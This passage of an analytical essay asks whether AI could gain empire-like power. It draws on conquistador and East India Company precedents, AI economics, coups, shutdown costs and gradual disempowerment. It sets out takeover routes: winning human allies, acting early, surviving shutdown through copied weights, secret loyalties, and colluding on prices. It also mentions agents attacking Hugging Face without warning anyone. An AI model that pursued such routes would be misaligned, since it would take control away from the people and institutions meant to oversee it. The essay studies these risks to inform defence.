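Matching an empire would be easier. To own 20% of the world's physical capital, a company would need about $100 trillion, which it would reach after a little under seven doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take nearly seven years if everyone else's capital stayed constant. If everyone else's capital also doubled every year, the company's share would not grow.

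### Doing the work and keeping the money

AI could do a fifth of the world's work without anyone receiving a fifth of the world's income. Suppose a digital worker does $100,000 worth of work and costs $10,000 to run each year. A monopolist could charge almost $100,000 for it and keep nearly $90,000. If several companies sell equally good AI, each can win customers by undercutting the others until the price falls close to $10,000. The customers then keep most of the $90,000, and the AI companies make almost no profit.

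Davidson gives the example of American AI directing German workers and factories to build advanced robots. If one American company had the only suitable AI, it could take most of the profit. But if several American companies competed for the contract, most of the profit could go to the Germans, who would also own the robots. This could happen even if the United States had a large lead in AI.

The customers might also have competitors, which would force them to lower their own prices. The gains would then go to shoppers or to the owners of anything still scarce, such as land, mines and factories. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5, 94% of income goes to physical work and whatever it needs.

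In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explains how competition could break down. If the best AI continues to require huge investments and secret knowledge, only a few companies will be able to supply it. They can sell it worldwide, and almost every business may come to need it. They might then use their profits to buy companies in other industries, such as energy and logistics. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and accepts that it depends on how easily others can catch up with the leading models. Cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 suggest that catching up wasn't too hard in 2026.

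Competition could also be an obstacle for instances acting for themselves. If they competed to offer the lowest price, almost all the gains would go to their human customers, though they could become rich as a group by secretly agreeing to raise their prices.

In 2026, leading AI companies' annual revenue was about $120 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Spending on AI chips and data centres was around eight times as much, so investors clearly expected far higher revenue later. Dividing $120 billion among the 46 million digital workers estimated for the five leading labs gives about $2,600 each. An average human worker produces more than 12 times that. The comparison is very rough, since many people use AI for free and companies such as Google and Meta use much of their AI themselves. The gap could mean that customers are paying less than the work is worth, or that the estimate of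 46 million is too high.

Revenue isn't a good measure of how much AI contributes. It overstates what AI companies add because it includes money they pay to suppliers, but it leaves out anything customers gain beyond the price they pay. Still, if AI were already making the whole economy much more productive, there should be signs of it in other data.

By late 2026, there were few signs that AI was having large economic effects. Binder notes that people adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. But according to Noahpinion, most people use AI every day and still live basically the same lives. METR estimated that even inside Anthropic, the pace of progress had only roughly doubled.

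Economists disagree about how much this should affect forecasts. Binder criticises a prominent estimate that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years, because it essentially assumed that AI would never improve beyond its abilities in 2023. Shulman argues that slow growth so far is to be expected, because computers have been able to do only a small part of the economy's work, and even 10 million new H100s would add little to the thinking that 8 billion people already do. On this view, growth would pick up late, once AI could do most jobs from start to finish. That is plausible, but it means that several more years of ordinary growth would do little to settle the question.

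AI companies' revenue would have to grow about 200-fold to reach 20% of current world output. That would take nearly eight years if revenue doubled every year, or just under five if it tripled.

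## How small groups came to rule large populations

The largest empires held a big share of world output, but some of the people who built them started with almost nothing. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, used three such conquests to argue that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He thinks a small group with a modest edge can sometimes be enough.

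If so, a population of human-level AIs might be able to rule like an empire with less than a fifth of the world economy. But that depends heavily on why these conquests succeeded, and Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian.

### Cortés in Mexico

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The expedition was illegal because the governor of Cuba had appointed Cortés to lead it and then changed his mind. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, Cortés addressed this by founding a town whose council elected him captain, which put him directly under the Spanish crown.

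Cortés could negotiate because of La Malinche, an enslaved woman who spoke Mayan and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. She translated Nahuatl into Mayan, and a Spaniard who had learned Mayan after a shipwreck translated her Mayan into Spanish. With her help, and after some bloody battles, Cortés won over the Totonacs and the Tlaxcalans, who resented or opposed Aztec rule. He entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him for months.

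This arrangement collapsed in 1520. Cortés went to the coast to fight a larger Spanish force that the governor had sent to arrest him, and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fought their way out at the end of June with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala.

By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, according to Kokotajlo, who took his figures from Wikipedia. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. So the battle that ended the Aztec Empire was between two Indigenous armies, one of which had a small Spanish contingent.

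The Spanish contingent still mattered because it had steel weapons and horses and held the coalition together. A shipbuilder among the Spaniards also organised the construction of 13 boats, which helped them control the lake around the city. Kokotajlo notes that most modern historians think few Aztecs seriously believed the Spaniards were gods, so that popular story explains much less.

### Pizarro in Peru

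Francisco Pizarro had even fewer people. He brought down the Inca Empire, which was much bigger than the Aztec one, with 168 men and 67 horses, according to *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008).

Smallpox had probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did. An epidemic killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. Pizarro arrived in 1532, just after one of them, Atahualpa, had won. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting and came with unarmed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed the group and took Atahualpa hostage.

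Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an ambush without a large allied army, but he needed allies to conquer the Inca empire. He ruled through Atahualpa for several months, killed him, then took the capital with the help of Inca factions and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. They completed the conquest only in 1572, 40 years after the ambush.

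Pizarro had an advantage in experience over the Incas. Kokotajlo reports from his later reading, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, that Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand and used a similar strategy, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. If the Inca court had known, it probably would not have let Pizarro near the emperor.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

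Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to control the sea trade between Asia and Europe by seizing the ports it depended on. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. A few hundred soldiers from India's Malabar coast joined them when he took Goa in 1510, and again when he took Malacca in 1511.

Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the entrance to the Red Sea open to his rivals, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success in writing that he had completed his plan by 1513. Portugal's achievement was still remarkable for such a small and distant kingdom.

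Disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, and their opponents already had guns and steel. Subrahmanyam and Parker contrast this with America, where the Spaniards' opponents had never met steel weapons or firearms. They write that 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire. The Portuguese advantage was at sea, where their sailing ships carried heavy guns. On land they relied on fortresses designed for artillery to hold what they had captured.

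These advantages didn't extend far inland. Even where the Portuguese were militarily stronger in western India, they couldn't conquer and control large territories, according to Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*, a book on Portugal's wars. Albuquerque's case therefore shows that a small force could take valuable points in a trading network, but not that it could take over an empire.

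### The East India Company

The closest historical parallel to an AI company may be the English East India Company, which had shareholders, a head office in London and its own army. It had traded in India for about 150 years when its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, around 2,000 of them Indian, and the ruler had about 50,000.

Clive had arranged much of the result in advance. Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, had secretly agreed to change sides, and most of the opposing army stood by while a small part of it fought. Only about 20 of Clive's soldiers died. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler and received about £2.5 million in return, and Clive himself received £234,000.

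Eight years later, after another major battle, the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could now pay for an Indian army with Indian money, and it also borrowed from Indian bankers. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any Indian state, and by the early 1800s it had nearly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. It defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas, its last major rivals in central India, in 1818.

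About 60 years passed between Plassey and British dominance over most of India. The Company was a small group with few resources in 1757, but after 1765, and so for most of those 60 years, it was a rich state with shareholders.

The table sets out the main causes in each case. How much weight each one deserves is partly a matter of judgement.

| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, 1532–72 | Indian Ocean, 1506–15 | India, 1757–1818 |
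|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | About 1,000 | About 1,000 at Plassey |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 | Few at first, many later | A few hundred | About 2,000 at Plassey, nearly 200,000 later |
| Weapons and ships | Steel, horses, lake boats | Steel and horses | Heavy guns on ships, fortresses | Trained infantry, control of the sea |
| Experience and diplomacy | Earlier Caribbean conquests | Cortés's example | Decades on the African coast | 150 years of trade |
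| Rivalries among the conquered | Resentful subjects and enemies | Civil war | Competing ports and rulers | A divided court, a weak Mughal Empire |
| Disease | Helped from 1520 | Helped before Pizarro arrived | No help | No help |
| Support from home | Little, some of it hostile | Reinforcements | Regular fleets | Ships, troops and money |

In all four columns, the conquerors succeeded partly because they had useful experience that their opponents lacked and found a division to exploit. Disease and superior weapons on land are each missing from at least one case.

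### A thousand officials

After the British conquered India, very few of them governed it. The Indian Civil Service, the elite body that ran the administration, had roughly 1,000 officers in about 1900, almost all of them British. The provinces under direct British rule had about 230 million people, or about 230,000 for each officer. The rulers of the princely states managed most of their own internal affairs under British supervision. If those states are included, the ratio was about 300,000 people to each officer.

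One officer can't collect taxes from 230,000 people or keep order among them. Indian clerks kept the records, Indian police made the arrests, and landlords or village officials collected much of the revenue. The British officers headed this system, much of which they had inherited from earlier rulers. They decided policy, judged appeals, and could dismiss the people below them.

The ratio also leaves out the army. By this time Britain kept around 75,000 British soldiers in India, or one for every 3,900 people, and about twice as many Indian ones. Before 1857, Indian soldiers had outnumbered British ones by more than five to one. That year a large part of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the British nearly lost northern India. They regained control with troops from Britain and with Indian soldiers who had stayed loyal, many of them from Punjab. The British government then took over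 from the Company and permanently kept a higher proportion of British soldiers in the army.

Minority rule like this depends on most people doing their ordinary jobs and expecting everyone else to do the same. A clerk who resigned in protest would lose his salary, and another clerk would replace him. If all the clerks and soldiers had stopped work on the same day, British rule would have ended, but nobody could organise that.

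The threshold suggested earlier for political control was 1.6 billion people. Governing that many at the British ratio would take about 7,000 senior officials. The 46 million digital workers estimated for the five leading labs could fill these posts and, with one for every 35 people governed, replace the clerks too. They couldn't replace the police and soldiers unless they had robots or people who would obey them.

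### Kokotajlo's inference

Kokotajlo concludes from his three cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents at the start and is divided by infighting. He thinks it needs better technology and strategy than its opponents, but not much better.

He doesn't think technology can be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He also doesn't think it was all luck or genius, because several conquerors from the same small part of Europe succeeded within a few decades. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and the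 Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

The thought experiment is weaker than it looks because the 500 warriors would not only have lacked Cortés's experience but also have belonged to one of the region's existing factions. Their neighbours might therefore have been less willing to unite behind them, since being an outsider can help someone lead a coalition of groups that distrust each other.

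In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror does this by defeating rivals one at a time and becoming the leader everyone expects others to accept. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all opponents combined.

This helps explain how a modest edge could have such large effects. Going from 500 soldiers to 128,000 takes eight doublings. Suppose each doubling depends on winning one more gamble, such as a battle or a negotiation, and that a single loss ends the campaign. With an even chance each time, the probability of winning all eight is

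$$0.5^8 \approx 0.4\%.$$

If better weapons and more experience raise each chance to 90%, it becomes

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

In a toy model where a conqueror must win every battle in a series, one who is a bit less than twice as likely to win each battle is about 110 times as likely to win them all. Real campaigns can survive a defeat, though, as Cortés's did in 1520. The model also implies that even conquerors with a substantial edge would fail more often than not.

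Professional historians' work on north India provides some support for Kokotajlo. In 1526 Babur, who founded the Mughal Empire, defeated the much richer Sultan of Delhi at Panipat. Subrahmanyam and Parker report that Babur thought the Sultan could have crushed him by spending his treasure on mercenaries, but didn't. Counting an opponent's resources can be misleading if the opponent doesn't use them in time.

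Kokotajlo suggests that a war involving AI could be between two groups of people, one with AI advisers and one without, as well as between robots and humans. If the group with advisers won, the advisers might by then be the real rulers, and could use the people who obeyed them to suppress those who didn't.

### Was it disease?

Several commenters replied that Old World diseases, rather than strategy, destroyed the American empires. A StrategyPage review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman also describes disease as more decisive than military superiority in the Americas.

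The timing of the smallpox epidemic is Kokotajlo's best argument that Cortés could have conquered Mexico without it. The disease seems to have arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, who had already held Moctezuma captive for months. It killed Moctezuma's successor and many defenders of Tenochtitlan, but also many of Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo published predictions about this before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquest. Afterwards he thought Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. These estimates are one reader's impressions of an old book, though publishing the predictions in advance counts in his favour.

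The answer is weaker for Peru, where the epidemic helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo points out that even if disease had made the American empires ten times weaker, the Spaniards would still have beaten opponents a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand times. His critics reply that when most people in a society are dying, the damage goes beyond the loss of population, because the society may also lose its commanders and its harvests, and people may stop believing in its rulers.

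Divisions and succession crises are common without epidemics, and outsiders often exploit them, as Clive did in Bengal. But the later history of the Americas would probably have been very different without disease. By some estimates it eventually killed around 90% of the population, which made it much harder for the survivors to drive out the Spanish conquerors and settlers. Disease had the opposite effect in tropical Africa, where malaria killed so many Europeans that they conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. By then they had quinine and much better guns.

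Kokotajlo later added a caveat to his post that small groups can come to rule large populations at least in times of chaos. He withdrew the caveat after reading more history, but it seems right. In Mexico, Peru and Bengal, the conquerors arrived when many powerful people already wanted to replace whoever was in charge.

### Failures, and conquests that other people finished

Anyone who studies only Cortés and Pizarro will overestimate how often small expeditions succeed. Kokotajlo replies that the Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca. But he accepts that roughly six to twelve other parties wandered the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died out.

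Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had once sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. He had steel, horses and experience of America, but he found no empire to capture and made enemies of the people whose food he needed. The Maya were also harder to conquer than the Aztecs, because they had many small states instead of one capital. The last Maya kingdom fell in 1697. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post adds that local groups in Africa and Brazil sometimes played Europeans off against each other.

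An empire with a single ruler was vulnerable because whoever controlled the ruler could use the existing chain of command. Decentralised societies gave a conqueror more potential allies but no central chain of command to take over.

In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong non-Western states, rather than through superior weapons and tactics. For example, they traded with China and the Mughals on those empires' terms.

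On this view, calling Cortés the conqueror of Mexico repeats his own propaganda. The Tlaxcalans could say with some justification that they had used the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy. For years afterwards the Spaniards depended on Indigenous nobles and existing systems of tribute and forced labour, because they didn't speak the languages and couldn't have run the country themselves.

Kokotajlo accepts most of these facts but thinks they don't matter much to the comparison with AI. He focuses on when the conquered people lost their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out. If that happened by the mid-1520s, Mexico had lost its independence by then, however long it took Spain to control every village. This is a good reply, but it makes support from home more important than his account suggests. Mexico lost that chance partly because Spain kept sending ships and people, and a thousand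 stranded Spaniards might have ended up as one more faction.

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors were only slightly ahead is more doubtful. Subrahmanyam and Parker call the fighting in Mexico and Peru "deeply unequal". Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good, and that they were nearly wiped out several times. But he later ranked horses as the most important technology, and neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had any.

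Across the four cases, the speed and scale of conquest roughly followed the size of the advantage. A few hundred people overthrew empires where the gap in weapons was widest. When the gap was narrow, the Portuguese took ports, and the Company needed decades of tax revenue to conquer more. The cases support a more limited conclusion than Kokotajlo's. A modest advantage can be enough to win a foothold and allies, but taking a whole empire quickly has required a large advantage, a crisis, or both.

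### What carries over to AI

The cases best support the idea that AIs could gain power through people. An AI could gain influence by offering useful advice to a general or party leader who was losing, as Cortés offered to help the Tlaxcalans. Human rivalries would produce many such leaders. The AI could also take over the top of a company or ministry and leave the staff in place, so it wouldn't have to replace existing institutions.

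AIs would also know their opponents far better than the conquistadors knew theirs, and they would not need translators. Cortés sailed with little more than rumours, while a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about law, war and politics, including the history of these conquests.

An AI's opponents would be better informed than the Incas were about Pizarro. People can run the same model thousands of times, read records of what it did and retrain it, while the Incas had no comparable way to study Pizarro before fighting him. Warning can make a great difference. Dutch traders told Japan's government that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853, and in the following decades Japan modernised its army and economy and was never colonised. But testing can still miss a lot, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face show.

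The most important difference between AIs and the conquistadors is that AIs start without bodies or territory. A conquistador carried his own sword and could live off captured food, while an AI needs constant electricity and runs on chips in a building that other people own and guard. After their defeat in 1520, the Spaniards could walk to their allies in Tlaxcala, but an AI that lost its hardware would need an ally with a data centre. However, killing Pizarro's 168 men would have ended his expedition, whereas shutting down 168 instances of an AI achieves little if the weights survive somewhere else.

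Cortés and Pizarro gained respect by claiming to speak for a mighty king, and real reinforcements eventually followed. AIs have no such distant home base. Their nearest equivalent might be the next generation of models, but an AI can't count on those models to share its goals. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that the analogy assumes a failure of alignment and several competing AIs, some of which expect to become weaker relative to the others. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act early, as Cortés did when he sailed before the governor of Cuba could stop him.

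Pizarro's conquistadors killed each other over Peru, and Spain still kept it. This is some evidence that a group doesn't need perfectly shared goals to win. But each faction wanted to rule Peru for Spain, or at least for Spaniards. Rival AIs serving different owners would have less in common, and some would be working for the people under attack.

If AIs served a single owner, the East India Company would be a better model than Cortés, but the Company's directors failed to control Clive. They had wanted a trading post in Bengal and had told him to stay out of local politics. Clive and Cortés both exceeded their orders, and their superiors accepted the results because they were so profitable. An AI's owner might similarly be tempted to keep whatever the AI had seized without permission.

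## Whether economic weight could become political control

A company that received a fifth of world output would keep that income only as long as courts recognised its property and governments chose not to tax most of it away. If someone broke into its data centres, it would have to call the police. A government has its own police, makes its own laws and controls a territory where most people go along with its rule.

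The table compares what three possible holders of power would have at the start. The last two columns both describe instances that serve one owner.

| What rule requires | Instances acting for themselves | A company that owns instances | A government that commands instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | None | Yes, while courts enforce it | Yes, and it can change the law |
| Taxation | None | Can charge customers, who may refuse | Yes |
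| Armed force | None without people or machines that obey | Security guards | Army and police |
| Territory | None | Sites inside someone else's country | Yes |
| Consent | Would have to win it | Staff and customers | Officials and citizens |

### Wealth without rule

Rulers have often seized the wealth of very rich people and organisations. The Knights Templar, a religious order that lent money to kings, had property all over Europe. In 1307 Philip IV of France, who owed the Templars money, ordered the arrest of those in his kingdom, and the pope dissolved the order five years later. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and was funding opposition parties. He spent the next ten years in prison, and a state-owned company ended up with most of his oil business.

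Democracies have restrained wealth too, usually more gently. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil, but in 1911 it lost a Supreme Court case and had to split into 34 companies. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept his shares in the new companies and became even richer, though he no longer controlled the industry.

Wealth can still limit what a government does. Carvalho gives the example of France, which sharply raised taxes on top incomes in 2013. He says this raised little money and drove high earners abroad, and the government dropped the policy the next year. AI companies could have more leverage of this kind, since they can quickly move work to data centres in another country, though not the data centres themselves. But persuading a government to drop a tax is much easier than gaining the power to collect taxes. The East India Company went from trading to ruling territory,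 but it had an army and the British crown's permission to use it.

### How landowners lost their power

Many people expect humans to stay in charge even if AI does almost all the work, because humans would own the AI and live off its earnings. Britain's landowners were in a similar position when the Industrial Revolution began. They owned most of the country's capital, which was mainly farmland, and dominated Parliament. Factories and railways needed huge investments, and landowners had the money.

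Over the following 150 years they lost most of their power anyway. Parliament gave more people the vote in stages from 1832, cheap American grain cut farm rents from the 1870s, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws.

This is partly because most of the growth came from new kinds of capital. Landowners could in principle have bought shares in all the new businesses, but the best ones often started small and paid for their own expansion, so outsiders never got the chance to invest. Landowners, who were used to judging farmland, also didn't know what a factory would earn, so they couldn't charge an industrialist the full value of a site. Even investors who owned part of a factory usually knew far less about it than its manager did. Owners of companies run by AI would have all of these problems, and the managers might also think much faster than the owners could.

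A small loss can add up. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, newcomers take a fraction $\ell$ of the original owners' share. After $n$ doublings the owners have

$$(1-\ell)^n$$

of what they started with. If $\ell$ is 10%, they lose half their share in about seven doublings. With economic growth of 3% a year that would take about 150 years, but if output doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, it would take only seven.

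The owners can stop the decline in their share if they control taxation. If they take back a fraction $r$ of the newcomers' share during each doubling, that share settles at $\ell/(\ell + r)$. With $\ell$ at 10% and $r$ at 40%, the newcomers never get more than 20%. British landowners lost this power when other people got the vote.

The comparison has serious limits. Industrialists were people, who could own factories and stand for Parliament. An AI's earnings belong to its owner, so AIs receive nothing unless the law changes or people hold property for them. The history therefore gives more reason to expect today's rich to lose influence to the founders of AI companies than humans to lose influence to AI. The aristocracy's decline was also slow. A marquess was prime minister until 1902, and some aristocratic families who own land in central London are still among the richest in Britain.

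### Switching it off

AIs acting for themselves would face much larger obstacles than a rich person does. No country allows an AI to own property, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI couldn't be the named inventor on a patent. The law already lets companies own property, though they aren't people, and it could one day treat AIs the same way, but governments would have to decide to do it.

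Until then, an AI would need people to hold property for it. If one of them kept the property, the AI couldn't sue. It could promise more money later in return for loyalty, but the holder would have to trust an AI that had no legal duty to pay. Criminal organisations can't enforce their agreements in court either, and they often use violence instead, which would be harder for an AI without a body.

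AIs also depend on people to keep their hardware running. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies and are in the United States, so those companies or the US government could switch off a large share of them. Data centres need electricity and staff to replace broken parts. Replacement chips come from factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. If AIs cut themselves off from human society before robots could do all this work, their numbers would shrink as the hardware wore out.

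Karnofsky accepts in Cold Takes that people's ability to switch off servers would hinder AIs, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He expects a large population of AIs to find human allies. He also expects people to spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly giving it control of robots and weapons. By the time the danger was clear, people might hesitate to act, as countries hesitate to attack many small states that could hurt them badly.

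The point about dependence is the strongest part of this reply. The leading AI companies' revenue in 2026 was about $120 billion a year, so switching everything off for a month would have cost them about $10 billion. If AI produced 20% of world output, a month without it would cost about $2 trillion, and more if other businesses couldn't operate without it. Suppose a shutdown would prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost a year of world output, about $120 trillion. It would be worth the cost if the chance of that disaster was above

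$$\frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{\$120\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.008\%$$

at 2026 levels of use, but only if it was above 1.7% once AI produced a fifth of everything. A government would need 200 times as strong a reason to act. (Customers lose more than the price they pay, so both costs are probably too low.) In practice the difference could be even greater, because the politicians who ordered the shutdown would get blamed for its costs and might never be able to prove that there had been a danger.

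The reply is weaker as an argument that AIs could match an empire. It assumes that AIs would cooperate with one another, including most of the ones that people would use to find and stop the others. A safe refuge would also fall far short of an empire. North Korea has deterred much stronger countries for decades, but it rules about 26 million people, a sixtieth of the 1.6 billion suggested earlier as the threshold for political control. AIs with a refuge would still have to win over or defeat governments that by then knew about them.

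### An owner who needs fewer people

The obstacles are much smaller for a person who commands AIs, especially one who already runs a government. That person can own property, give lawful orders to an army and keep the power stations running.

Rulers have always needed many people to obey them. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but troops wouldn't storm the building where the president of Russia was holding out, and the coup collapsed in three days. Plotters also have to keep their plans secret, which is much easier with ten people than with a thousand.

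Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or army could replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal only to that person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later rely on. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain an advantage over everyone else.

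They are mostly concerned with AI that is better than people at planning, persuasion or designing weapons. Exclusive access to human-level AI would give a smaller advantage, though still a large one for a few insiders with millions of skilled workers. Replacing officials would take no more than human-level AI. The East German secret police employed about one person for every 180 citizens. At that ratio, watching 1.6 billion people would take about 9 million staff. That is only a fifth of the digital workers estimated earlier for the five leading labs, though those workers would have to be good enough at the job.

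Soldiers would be harder to replace, because robots are far behind software. For at least the first few years, a ruler would probably still need thousands of people willing to use force against their neighbours. AI could make it harder for them to organise a refusal in secret, but they would still be able to refuse.

AIs could also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against such help and to check their models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Because copies share weights, a model that reliably refused would be like an army in which every soldier refused at once. But whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to comply, so the refusal would last only if someone else could check which version was running.

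The owner might not end up in charge either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to hand over that power, and has few people left who could control it. A human's takeover attempt could therefore make an AI takeover easier. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face warned OpenAI, which makes this worry more concrete.

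*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. This would make it harder for one owner to dominate, but it would offer less protection against instances acting for themselves, because no single government could switch most AI off.

### When companies and the state merge

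Carvalho describes how a company could gain political power without defying the state. In his scenario, the US government is competing with China and wants to stay ahead, so it exempts AI companies from rules such as those on land use and energy. It then helps to pay for their work, limits competition between them and protects their models from theft. Eventually it becomes hard to say where the companies end and the government begins. Part of this has precedents, such as Ford's factories switching from cars to bombers during the Second World War.

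The companies would then gain power over their customers through what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. If going back to human staff would now cost $12 million, the supplier can raise its price to almost $12 million. A second supplier or a long contract would prevent this, which is one reason Carvalho emphasises competition policy.

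Carvalho thinks AI companies could also put pressure on whole countries by withdrawing their AI, which would in effect be a strike by much of the workforce. At home, a government would lose income tax as people lost their jobs, just when more of them needed support. It would have to tax AI companies instead, and he expects the companies to demand a say in how it spent the money.

It seems plausible, but not inevitable, that economic weight would become political control. A government that gets most of its revenue from one industry has strong reasons both to accommodate that industry and to control it. Many oil-producing countries took over their oil companies in the 1970s. Whether AI companies could avoid a takeover would depend on whether the government could run the AI without them.

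Carvalho thinks that even if cheap, widely available AI prevented this much concentration, the companies that sell applications could still become very powerful, as Google and Facebook did on an internet that neither owned.

Carvalho's deeper worry doesn't require a monopoly. He draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared revolution. Elites also needed healthy, educated workers, and unrest could stop their factories. If AI did the work and robots kept order, elites would have less reason to make such concessions or to keep those they had already made. Carvalho compares this to the decline of the samurai, whose skill with swords lost its value once conscripted peasants had modern rifles.

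### Control that people give away

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that competition would push people to let AI make more and more decisions. A company that waits for a manager to approve each step loses customers to one that doesn't. They are writing about AI that does every valuable task better than people, but a human-level AI that works faster and costs less would create much the same pressure.

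They also expect power to become centralised, because a slightly better AI can be copied onto all the available hardware and might eventually dominate the rest. That step is less convincing. A rival doesn't hand over its chips just because another AI is better, and the small gaps between the leading models in late 2026 had not led to one company doing all the work.

The most detailed version of this argument is Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

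1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people's interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them by making choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. They also have influence because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose the influence that came with it, and their choices start to matter less too.
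4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, since companies can use money to influence politics and governments set the rules for making money.
6. People could eventually lose almost all influence and become unable to secure even their basic needs.

Governments are the clearest example. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so they have a reason to keep citizens productive and fairly content. Soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd also limit what a government can order. If AI paid the taxes and did these jobs, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. AI might also write and apply laws too complicated for people to understand, which would make it hard for them to notice or object to what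 they had lost.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live off a resource such as oil instead of taxing their people and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison supports the argument, but Norway is an important exception. It has enormous oil revenue and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. How well a country is governed before AI takes over the work might therefore matter a great deal.

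None of the three systems could reliably correct the others, because the same change would be weakening all three at once. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, but they would get much of their information from AI. Consumers could boycott the companies, but unemployed people have little money to withhold.

People may not need to work to have political influence. Pensioners don't have jobs and mostly can't fight, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their votes and pay them generous pensions. This is good evidence that voting rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. However, most workers expect to become pensioners and many have parents who already are, whereas AIs would have no similar reason to care about people.

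Another objection is that AI could help citizens as well as replace them. Someone with a competent AI adviser would find it easier to understand a new law or notice that a company was cheating. This could make people more influential than they are now, provided the advisers served their users rather than the companies that sold them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument for treating technology as the driving force and people as passive. He says that in scenarios like this one, every feedback loop makes things worse and no organised opposition slows anything down. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he argues that history shows instead that an invention may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

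People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could set off strikes, bans or violence long before AI was able to. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

People seem very likely to resist, so the least plausible part of the scenario is a smooth slide with no opposition. But the argument mainly depends on whether resistance would work. A general strike is powerful because an economy needs its workers, and it would achieve little if AI could do their jobs. Opposition would therefore have to succeed while people still had something to withhold. Jedlička claims only that many futures besides a steady decline are possible, not that the outcome would necessarily be good.

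### Who was in control in 2026

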